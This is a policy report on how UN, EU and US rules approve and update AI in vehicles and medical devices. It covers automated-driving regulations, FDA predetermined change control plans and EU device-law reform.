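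Regulation 155 made some allowance for such cars. For types first approved before 1 July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have followed a certified system during development could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. It could also replace a listed defence that was technically infeasible with another one. Carmakers still withdrew models, probably because even this easier route cost more than the remaining sales were worth. Those cars were close to replacement, so the withdrawals are little guide to the cost for a new design.

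The withdrawals also don't show whether the old Macan was easier to attack than its successor, or how many attacks the regulation prevented. To measure the safety benefit, researchers would need the number of successful attacks per million vehicles, both for approved types and for older types with similar connections. For Regulation 156, useful measures would include the share of updates that failed, needed a second update to fix them or led to a recall.

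Authorities and manufacturers should hold much of this information, since Regulation 155 requires yearly reports and Regulation 156 requires a record of every update. But neither regulation requires anyone to publish results, so the data that could show a safety benefit can stay private. Even if the reports were published, a rise in reported attacks could mean that manufacturers had become better at finding attacks, which Regulation 155 obliges them to look for.

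Audits may also be inconsistent, because each authority decides what minimum performance it expects for each requirement. An authority must upload its methods to a shared database at least 14 days before its first approval, and other authorities can comment. Countries can use this process to spot a lenient authority, but it depends on somebody reading the files and objecting.

Germany reported a case in which one authority issued the cybersecurity certificate and another approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In May 2026, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should issue the certificate and approve the vehicle. The trade associations for carmakers, suppliers, and bodywork and trailer builders oppose this, because a manufacturer that uses several authorities would need several certificates for one management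 system. They would instead let authorities agree to rely on each other's certificates. Carmakers and suppliers had earlier suggested that the approving authority could demand more information about the system and refuse approval if it did not get enough. The working group discussed the dispute in September without reaching consensus.

The industry's version would solve most of the information problem at lower cost. It would not solve the enforcement problem, because an authority that finds a weakness in a manufacturer's processes cannot withdraw a certificate that another country issued. The same dispute would arise over any certificate for how a manufacturer manages AI.

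### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

The Netherlands proposed such a certificate on 22 October 2026, in a presentation for a UN working group on AI in vehicles. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, an AI management system would operate alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover the manufacturer's data, model development, verification and validation, control of changes, and monitoring in operation. The proposal draws on the car industry's safety standards and on ISO/IEC 42001. Because it would regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes rather than technical requirements, authorities would not need AI test procedures for each product or a new approval for each model update.

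There are good practical reasons for this. Authorities could not approve weekly releases fast enough, and drivers would be left with a faulty model while they waited for its replacement. Carmakers and authorities also know how to run this kind of audit from their experience with Regulations 155 and 156. Depending on its wording, a rule on controlling changes could cover the spoken advice that now falls outside type approval. It could also cover a model on a supplier's server, because it would apply to the company's decisions rather than to files arriving in the car.

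The danger is that the audit replaces a product check, as it could with the pump company's 50 per cent threshold. The maker of the agent that warns 40 metres too late could follow its certified procedure exactly and still release the model, unless somebody measured the warning distance on wet roads and compared it with a limit. The maker might then discover the fault through monitoring, after drivers had crashed.

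The Dutch proposal describes the new system as complementary, so the existing tests of brakes and steering would presumably remain. The risk is greatest for functions without their own tests, such as spoken advice, and for approved functions that a new AI model can change. If the new certificate followed the pattern of the others and lasted three years, a carmaker that released a new model every week could send out about 150 models under it.

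It also conflicts to some extent with a document the World Forum adopted in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the document recommends that software updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The document is only guidance, and "significantly" leaves some room. A minor model update could avoid re-approval under both texts. But if the Netherlands wants to exempt model updates in general, however much they change an approved function, the World Forum would have to abandon its own advice to agree.

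A better arrangement would combine the Dutch audit with a small set of product tests and an agreed range for each result, as with the pump. At the first approval, the technical service would measure the agent's warning distances on recorded road scenes, including wet roads, and the carmaker would repeat the tests for each update. The authority should keep some scenes secret so the carmaker cannot train the model to pass. Most updates would still go out without delay, but the new model in the example would need a new approval.

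The World Forum would also have to choose what happens when an AI certificate expires. Under Regulation 156, existing vehicle approvals remain valid when the update certificate expires. Regulation 155 is stricter, because expiry reopens the approvals that relied on the certificate. The stricter rule suits AI better if the certificate is the authority's main reason for trusting models it has never tested. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the AI working group must prepare a formal document by June 2027, so it has about seven months to decide whether to take up the Dutch idea.

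## Cars: approving automated driving that relies on learned models

Regulations 155 and 156 control how a carmaker protects and changes its software, but neither covers how well the car drives. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted two sets of rules that do, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. These systems combine hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period.

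Only some versions of the car agent come under these rules. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, includes perception, decisions and vehicle control in the driving task but excludes the choice of destination or route. The rules therefore don't cover an agent that only plans the journey, however capable it is. An agent that changes speed and lane while a driver supervises counts as driver assistance, which falls under the separate UN Regulation 171. Regulation 185 applies when the agent does all the driving, whether or not a person must be ready to take over.

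### Adopted but not yet in force

Regulation 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, so an approval from one country will count in every other country that applies the regulation. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the Agreement's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, and no authority can grant an approval under it before then. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the regulation will cover cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles.

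GTR 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined and which does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory should start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its own law, but can decline if it gives the World Forum written reasons. Since the vote, NHTSA has invited comments until 31 July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, so American carmakers face no new binding requirement yet. China's representative said in January that China's national regulation would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A company that sold its agent in Europe, the United States and China could reuse much of its evidence but would still have to go through three procedures.

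### What the manufacturer has to show

Both documents require the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer supports its claim to meet these requirements with a safety management system, tests, a safety case and a plan for monitoring cars in use.

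The authority or its technical service audits the safety management system, much as it audits cybersecurity under Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the check of the safety policy alone covers the company's principles and objectives, its recognition of risks throughout the system's life, its organisational structure, its commitment to safety and its methods of engaging staff.

The tests take place in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation lets the manufacturer run thousands of rare or dangerous scenes, track tests show whether the real car behaves as it did in simulation, and road tests expose it to unscripted situations. Because so much depends on the simulation, the manufacturer has to show that it is credible. In the January 2026 draft, this included the qualifications of the staff who run the simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which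 represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected to that level of detail.

The safety case then connects the tests to the claim. For the car agent, one claim might be that it never hits stationary traffic on a wet motorway. The company could argue that the agent either detects the traffic from further away than its stopping distance or slows down until it can. Its evidence would be the simulated approaches, the track runs and the road logs. An assessor can reject the claim if, for example, every track run took place in light rain. The draft also called for an independent review of the safety case but, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out, did not say whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The authority may run its own tests to confirm the results.

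After sale, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on wider trends, according to the Consumer Reports (2026) comments on the draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports wanted more data, including the distance driven with the system switched on, because crash counts alone don't give a crash rate. A looser threshold seems safer while nobody knows which small incidents precede serious ones, though it produces some useless reports.

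The European Commission has started to look for such early signs. It tested indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Time to collision scored 0.832. But the records come from human drivers, and a learned model may give different signs before it crashes. The Commission also wants manufacturers to prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan makes particular sense for learned models because every car with the same version has the same weakness.

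General guidance says that a person should be able to stop an agent at any time, but UN experts are finding this requirement hard to write for cars. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that readers could take the current text to mean that the system must start handing over control whenever the user asks. For systems that need no human fallback, they propose that the handover start only if the system can detect that the user is available to drive. The system would then reduce its control gradually and keep the car safe until the handover was complete.

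Under Regulation 185, authorities approve vehicles, so a company that supplies the agent to several carmakers also faces a separate audit for each vehicle type. In October the UK suggested approving the driving system as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do for some other vehicle parts, so that the supplier would need only one audit. The UK also listed the drawbacks: the requirements are hard to divide, supplier and carmaker might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

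### Few fixed pass marks

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the expert group, told the World Forum in March that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). The law firm Sidley also notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

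An emergency-braking regulation can specify a speed and a target and require the car to stop in time. An automated driving system has to handle so many situations that a published list of such tests would cover only a small part of them.

The drawback of using a careful human driver as the benchmark is that it is vague. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². Braking takes about 12 metres. A careful driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds travels another 11 metres before braking and stops just short of the pedestrian. One who reacts in 1.2 seconds needs almost 29 metres in total and hits the pedestrian. A manufacturer could therefore describe a collision in this situation as unavoidable if it chose the slower driver for comparison, but would have to count it as a failure if it chose the faster one.

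The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports agree that the benchmark needs objective criteria. Until those exist, the Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, while Consumer Reports wants independent assessment so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance opposes review before sale in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Consumer Reports has the better argument, because "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than a careful driver, and without outside review only the company would judge whether its cars met either standard.

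The UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark, whether by modelling a reference driver or by listing the behaviours of a good one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The explanation would show whether a manufacturer chose 0.8 or 1.2 seconds, but not which is right. The World Forum may adopt the full guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

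The rules set few pass marks, so much depends on the skill of the authority that grants the approval. Switzerland asked in January whether the draft's provisions on authorities' competence also applied to countries that only receive approvals, and the UK replied that they applied only to the granting authority. The other countries therefore have to trust its judgment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that any jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft expected. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, but in October the UK also found gaps in the rules that assessors use. Some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

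### When the model changes

AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156, so the update certificate will still matter. It is less clear how much the driving system can change before the authority has to review the safety case again. The expert group lists "system updates and thresholds" as work for its second phase, which suggests that its members consider the question open.

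A safety case could handle updates better than a software identification number does, because it records which evidence supports which claim. If the company modifies how the agent plans lane changes, it can look up every claim that depends on that planning and repeat the supporting tests.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that extensive documentation will freeze specifications and slow improvements. It also wants manufacturers to be able to make incremental changes to the operational design domain without full recertification. That is reasonable for adding one more motorway junction of a familiar kind, but not for adding snow, because regulators could infer little from the old evidence about how the agent drives in snow, even if the software stayed the same.

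### The EU's narrower rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. It does not cover a private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go. The EU also limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year.

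The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Read literally, this standard is easier to meet than the UN's, because manually driven vehicles include those with tired and drunk drivers. But the manufacturer must also take account of any available data on competent and careful driving when it sets its acceptance criteria, so the difference may be small in practice. In both systems, the manufacturer largely decides what to measure.

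Some requirements include numbers. For instance, when the system can no longer drive, it must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², unless there is a severe failure. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres.

The EU regulation is more specific about updates than the summaries of Regulation 185. It requires compliance with Regulation 156 and gives the driving software its own identification number. Each recorded event, such as a collision or an abandoned lane change, must be traceable to the software version in use at the time. A manufacturer can also get separate approval for software meant for cars already on the road, an idea still under discussion at the UN in September.

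These rules also give an authority more information about remotely hosted models. The manufacturer's application must describe functions outside the vehicle, such as those on a back-end server. If the car agent sent difficult scenes to a supplier's model, that model should appear in the approval file, and EU vehicle law requires the manufacturer to report changes to what the file records. The authority would learn of a replacement this way only if the file named the model's version, because an entry such as "cloud-based planning support" would stay accurate however often the supplier replaced the model.

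In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the 1,500 limit for valet parking and added technical requirements. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its direction of travel. The amendment also requires manufacturers to extend their safety management to suppliers and service providers, for example through contracts.

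For parking, the EU went back to something like a conventional vehicle test. Testers place an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops. This is possible because driving slowly in a car park involves far fewer surprises than driving in a city. The test's weakness is that the manufacturer specifies the size of the object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. A manufacturer whose system missed small children could declare a larger object, unless the authority objected. The authority has the means to object, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios, but different authorities may set different standards.

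### Driver assistance and the Tesla approval

Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible and the system must check that the driver is paying attention. Carmakers do not have to fit such systems, but any they fit must meet the regulation's requirements. An amending act published on EUR-Lex adds these systems to the EU's table of rules for whole-vehicle approval, so that carmakers can sell unlimited numbers of cars with them.

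| | Regulation 171 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The driver, with help from the system | The system | The system, in some cases with a person ready to take over |
| Where | Roads for which the manufacturer designed the system | Predefined areas, fixed routes and car parks | Any operational design domain the safety case supports |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force, with a 1,500-a-year limit except for parking | Adopted, in force from January 2027 unless too many countries object |

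Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on neural networks to steer, brake and change lanes while the driver watches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it in 2026. Tesla had announced in November 2025 that it would show compliance with Regulation 171 for the functions it covered. For functions the regulation did not yet allow, such as lane changes that the system starts while the driver's hands are off the wheel, Tesla would seek an exemption.

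The exemption comes from Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must describe its tests and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. The national authority can then grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other member states may accept it, but a full EU approval requires the Commission's authorisation. The procedure suits a learned system quite well because it requires equivalent safety without prescribing a design. It also places a heavy burden on the first authority, which must decide what counts as equivalent when no regulation describes the function.

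An approval of this kind is weak evidence that the model could drive alone, because the authority assesses the model and the driver together, as a notified body would assess the advisory pump agent together with the nurse. If the model improves until it makes a serious mistake only once a month, drivers may stop watching closely, and the combination could become less safe. After a major update, the carmaker would therefore have to test drivers' attention as well as the model.

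### When one model does the whole driving task

Older automated driving systems usually have separate parts that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system uses a single model for everything from perception to the driving decision. Japan presented a paper on such systems to the UN expert group in October 2026. It said they could respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. It also said that outsiders have little insight into how the model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

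End-to-end models also remove much of the advantage of a safety case when the software changes. In a system with separate parts, the company can replace the path planner and keep most of its evidence about detecting pedestrians. In an end-to-end model, planning and detection depend on the same weights. Retraining the model to handle roundabouts could make it worse at detecting cyclists at night, so the company would have to repeat tests for every claim, even those that seem unrelated to roundabouts.

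Learned models also make it harder to record why an event happened. The EU regulation requires the system to store the reason for an event "as appropriate". A conventional planner can record that it abandoned a lane change because a motorcycle was approaching, but an end-to-end model may produce only the steering command. The European Commission submitted a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems in March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), and the subject is on the list for the second phase.

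The World Forum set up a separate working group on AI in March 2025, after the UK and Germany proposed it. The group's April 2026 draft lists risks at five stages: specification, model design and training, data management, verification and validation, and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft also says that current regulations may need evaluation because of how companies test and update AI. The group has not yet said which provisions fall short.

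The draft defines AI as neural networks and similar systems trained by machine learning. This covers the model in the car agent but does not mention the agent's prompts, tools, permissions or stored memory. The group should add them before it submits its formal document, since the World Forum has extended the group's mandate to June 2027 and members are already reorganising the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the document is due 12 weeks before the June session, so the group has until about the end of March.

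According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum's 2024 advice on renewing certification after significant AI updates began as a draft resolution, but the experts renamed it a guidance document because the work was not mature enough. To follow this advice, a company with an end-to-end model would have to retest every certified function after each update.

### Technology-neutral rules or rules for AI

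Manufacturers want rules that specify what a car must achieve and leave the method to them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that such rules let companies innovate while meeting defined safety outcomes. There is also a good safety argument for them, since a pedestrian needs the same protection whether a neural network or hand-written code controls the brakes, and a rule aimed at one kind of model could be out of date before it took effect. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the technology-neutral approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

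The argument for neutral rules is weaker for evidence than for outcomes. An assessor can read hand-written code to trace why the car brakes and look for conditions in which it would not. With a learned model, the assessor needs to know what the training data contained, how the company checked it for gaps, and whether an update made any earlier ability worse. Neutral rules permit these questions, but an authority with little experience of AI may not think to ask them. Khastgir's department at Warwick proposed guidance on assessing AI datasets in September 2025, so it is possible to support neutral rules and still want AI-specific evidence.

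The best arrangement would hold every technology to the same pass marks and require more evidence for learned models. Every system would have to stop for the same pedestrian at the same distance, but a manufacturer with an end-to-end model would also have to document its training data and repeat the full set of safety tests after retraining. Manufacturers concerned about the cost could run most of those tests in simulation, and a company that retrains every week needs an automated test suite anyway.

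The second-phase expert group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Its mandate requires regulatory proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, but Japan's paper leaves open the possibility of requirements specific to end-to-end systems. The group decides by consensus. If members cannot agree on such requirements, they could use the guidance document to tell assessors what evidence to request from manufacturers of learned models. Issuing guidance would be quicker than amending the regulation, but a manufacturer could refuse to follow it.

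## Medical devices: approving future changes in advance

A carmaker that retrains its driving model still cannot know beforehand which updates will require it to go back to the authority. US law, by contrast, lets medical device makers ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device.

### How an American change plan works

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the federal law on medical devices. Under that section, a maker can skip the new application that a change would normally require if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The section covers premarket approval and the 510(k) route, and the FDA accepts plans through De Novo as well. The FDA also publishes non-binding advice for AI. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations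 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updated one from December 2024. It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Suppose the pump agent relies on a separate detector, a model that reads the patient's monitor and warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure. The company wants to retrain the detector every three months. The company's plan would need three parts.

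In the description of modifications, the company lists the changes it intends to make and the performance it expects from each. Here, it would retrain the detector on recordings from more hospitals, but keep the same type of model, monitor signals and adult patient population. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed in advance. FDA guidance calls for test data that was not used in training, generally from different sites. In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For instance, if the new recordings came mostly from young accident victims, the detector could get worse for elderly patients, so the protocol would need a separate test for that group.

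The FDA reviews every change in the plan when it authorises the device. After that, the company runs the protocol itself and can release each version that passes without further approval. The FDA therefore relies heavily on the company's own testing. If the company skips a step or releases a version that failed, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded in law, and the FDA can pursue seizure or an injunction.

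The FDA also recommends that the labelling mention the plan and, after an update that affects users, describe what changed, how the company tested the change and how the device now performs. A nurse would learn more from such labelling than the driver in the earlier example did from a message about "improved hazard warnings".

Section 515C also guards against cumulative drift. A company that claims its new device is equivalent to the pump must compare the device with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version the pump's maker later changed under its plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

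### Changes a plan cannot cover

A maker must generally submit a new application when a change affects the device's intended use. So the pump company could not use a pre-approved change plan to turn its adviser into an agent that sets the rate.

In 2024 the FDA also published a draft on plans for all medical devices. The law firm King & Spalding quotes the draft's advice that a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The FDA Group, a consulting firm separate from the agency, says the changes that do not suit a plan include fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations and most changes that may need new clinical data.

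Under this approach, the company would need a new application to offer the pump for children. The plan also would not cover repairs for unexpected faults, because nobody can specify a repair before knowing what is wrong. The ordinary rules on device changes would determine whether such a repair needed a new application.

However, a plan can cover learning without human involvement, because the AI guidance expressly includes changes that software makes automatically. In principle, a pump that adjusted its own detector on the ward could have a plan. It would have to run the protocol's tests on itself before each change, using enough cases that clinicians had already labelled. Few wards would produce the hundreds of dangerous falls needed in a reasonable time.

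### One detector and two pass marks

The company retrains the detector and tests it on 400 dangerous falls. It catches 368 of them, or 92 per cent. Another 400 falls would give a slightly different figure, so the company calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval:

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.92 ± 0.027

The interval runs from about 89 to 95 per cent. The new version passes if the plan requires the lower end to be above 88 per cent, but fails if the plan requires it to be above 90 per cent, even though the detector caught more than 90 per cent of the falls in the test.

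The detector's true sensitivity may still be 90 per cent or higher, but the test was too small to rule out a lower figure. With the same 92 per cent result, the company would need about 710 falls to clear the higher floor. With 400 falls, the detector would need to catch 371, three more than it did. If the plan required only "sensitivity of at least 90 per cent", the company could decide, after seeing the result, whether the floor applied to the estimate or to the lower end.

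The protocol should also limit how often the company may try again. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88 per cent has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the lower floor by luck. If the company tested 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 per cent. If it reused the same 400 falls for every version, it would gradually learn which versions suit that particular test.

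Besides sensitivity, the plan needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that sounded the alarm every minute would catch every fall. It also needs rules for smaller groups of patients. If 40 of the 400 falls occurred in patients over 80 and the detector caught 37 of those, a method suited to small samples gives an interval from about 80 to 97 per cent. That result meets neither floor, so the company would have to find more elderly patients or agree with the FDA on a different rule for them.

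The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps to diagnose a lung disease, have already updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who did not appear in the training data. The protocol also required comparing the new version with the previous one in each subgroup, to confirm that it was not meaningfully worse. The pump company's plan should likewise combine fixed minimum targets with a comparison between versions.

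### Plans, recalls and clinical evidence in practice

Most authorised AI devices have no change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found plans for 28 of them (16.7 per cent). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where a maker can test every new version on the same set of images. The share may have risen since, because the FDA finalised its AI guidance only in December 2024. The study did not measure how many companies have used their plans.

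In the same study, only 77 of the 168 public summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. Some makers may have collected more than they published. But if a company never recorded these details in the tests for its original application, it cannot later check whether an update under its plan has made the device worse for a particular group.

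Many devices also reached the market with little clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed 903 devices. About 56 per cent reported a clinical performance study, and 24 per cent stated that none had been done. Very few of the studies were randomised. The evidence is limited partly because the 510(k) route often requires no new clinical study.

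*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices authorised by November 2024, about 6 per cent, had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, though this does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls. Because many of the devices were new, the 6 per cent figure is not a lifetime rate. A recall can also be a software correction that leaves the device in the hospital.

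The early recalls matter for change plans because a company that retrains every three months could release its first update before anyone has found the faults in the original version. It would make sense for the FDA to require some months of experience with the original version before the plan takes effect.

### Whether a plan can describe an agent

A change plan suits the detector because it gives one kind of answer, and a fixed test can measure how often that answer is right. The rest of the pump agent is harder to describe. If it may call any of ten tools at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences of calls, even ignoring what the tools return. It also explains its recommendations in free text, and two clinicians may disagree about whether an explanation is misleading.

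One possible answer is that a plan has to describe only the changes and the tests, not every output. The company could then seek approval for any version that respects the pump's dose limits and performs well enough on a large set of simulated patients. This approach is reasonable for correcting a drug name in the prompt, but not for switching to a new generation of the supplier's model, which is hardly a specific modification.

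The company would do better to divide the agent into parts and plan only for those it can specify. The FDA has not ruled on the changes below, so the answers are judgements based on the guidance.

| Change to the pump agent | Suitable for a plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Yes | The company can measure its answers against known cases |
| Clearer wording in the prompt | Yes, with the full set of tests | The change is specific, but its effects may not be |
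| Minor version of the supplier's model | Perhaps | The company needs the new version before release and the old one for comparison |
| New generation of the supplier's model | No | The original tests may miss its weaknesses |
| New tool | Usually not | It can introduce hazards the FDA has not considered |
| Permission to set the rate | No | It changes the intended use |

This division would put most routine updates in the plan and send the largest changes to the FDA. The pump would often run on an older model than the ones people use at work, which seems an acceptable drawback for a device that controls a drug.

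Regulators have started to examine generative AI devices, but they have settled little about agents. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and their use in mental health in November 2025, but such meetings only advise the agency and do not change the rules. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of AI devices covers risk assessment, data management, performance validation and monitoring for data drift. That monitoring could detect a change in the pump's patients, but it would not make the agent's possible actions easier to list.

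In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work together on the problems of particular AI devices. Its pilot, which ended in 2025, included two tools built on language models. Philips's tool drafted the conclusions of radiology reports, and Automedica's answered clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. A second round included products such as software that writes clinical notes. These tools produce text that a clinician can check before acting, so they are closer to the pump agent that advises than to the one that acts. Companies do not gain approval by taking part, but regulators need this practice before they can judge a plan for an open-ended system.

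### Changes under European device law

In the EU, the pump company must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. If the notified body has certified the device's technical file, the company also needs the body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether it can add a supplement to the certificate or must do a new assessment.

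From August 2028, the AI Act's test for substantial modification will also apply, and the two tests can give different results. If the notified body examined the plan for retraining the detector during the first assessment, the retraining is not a substantial modification under the AI Act. Device law may still require the notified body to approve the retraining, because it could affect the pump's performance. A European company with an excellent plan could therefore still have to wait for approval before each release, whereas an American plan would remove the need for a new application.

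The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities, and the AI Board, its equivalent for the AI Act, issued joint guidance in June 2025 on using the two laws together. The guidance encourages makers to keep one technical file and one quality system for both laws. DLA Piper explains that the notified body can then check compliance with both laws under the device law's procedure. The guidance is not binding. It also predates the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so it is not a reliable source for deadlines or the definition of a safety component.

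### The proposal to move device law to Section B

The European Commission proposed changing this arrangement on 16 December 2025. Its proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would simplify device law and amend Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the amendment would move medical devices to Section B of the annex, exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission applied particular ones through further legislation.

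In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to make this move through the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Medical Device Network. But the Council wanted to keep parallel requirements under both laws, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, and medical devices stayed in Section A. Taylor Wessing (2026) expected lawmakers to settle how the two laws fit together mainly through the device reform.

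The reform has advanced but is not yet law. By June, several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices, and some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. Health ministers agreed the Council's negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, so the pump company should keep preparing for both laws.

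The argument for the move is that one law would be simpler to follow. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that device law should remain the primary safety framework for medical AI, without duplicated work. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said the AI requirements would in effect move into device law's annex of general safety requirements. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells likewise expects the Commission to update that annex to take account of the AI Act, and to use common specifications for the details.

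Critics doubt that the replacement would be as strong. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposed Parliament's earlier attempt, warned that devices would keep the high-risk label without "meaningful high-risk obligations" and argued that copying requirements into device law would not close the gap. On the day ministers adopted their position, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticised it for reducing both independent checks and AI safety requirements. TÜV-Verband represents testing companies, which would lose work from fewer independent checks, but Health Action International has no such interest and raises a similar concern about AI.

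Health Action International's label is a little too strong, because device law would still require the pump company to manage risks, produce clinical evidence and satisfy a notified body. But the critics are right about the timing, because the replacement rules could come late, as with machinery, and until then an assessor would have no specific rules on training data or the agent's logs. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by keeping the AI Act's requirements in force until the new ones apply.

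Moving the pump to Section B would also remove it from the AI Act's exception for planned changes to learning systems. The company would depend instead on what the reformed device law allowed, so a maker that wants to plan its updates has reason to read the reform's provisions on changes as closely as those on AI.

### Utah's staged permission to prescribe

Utah has been trying a different method, in which an AI system gains independence as it treats more patients. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and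 after that they check only a weekly sample.

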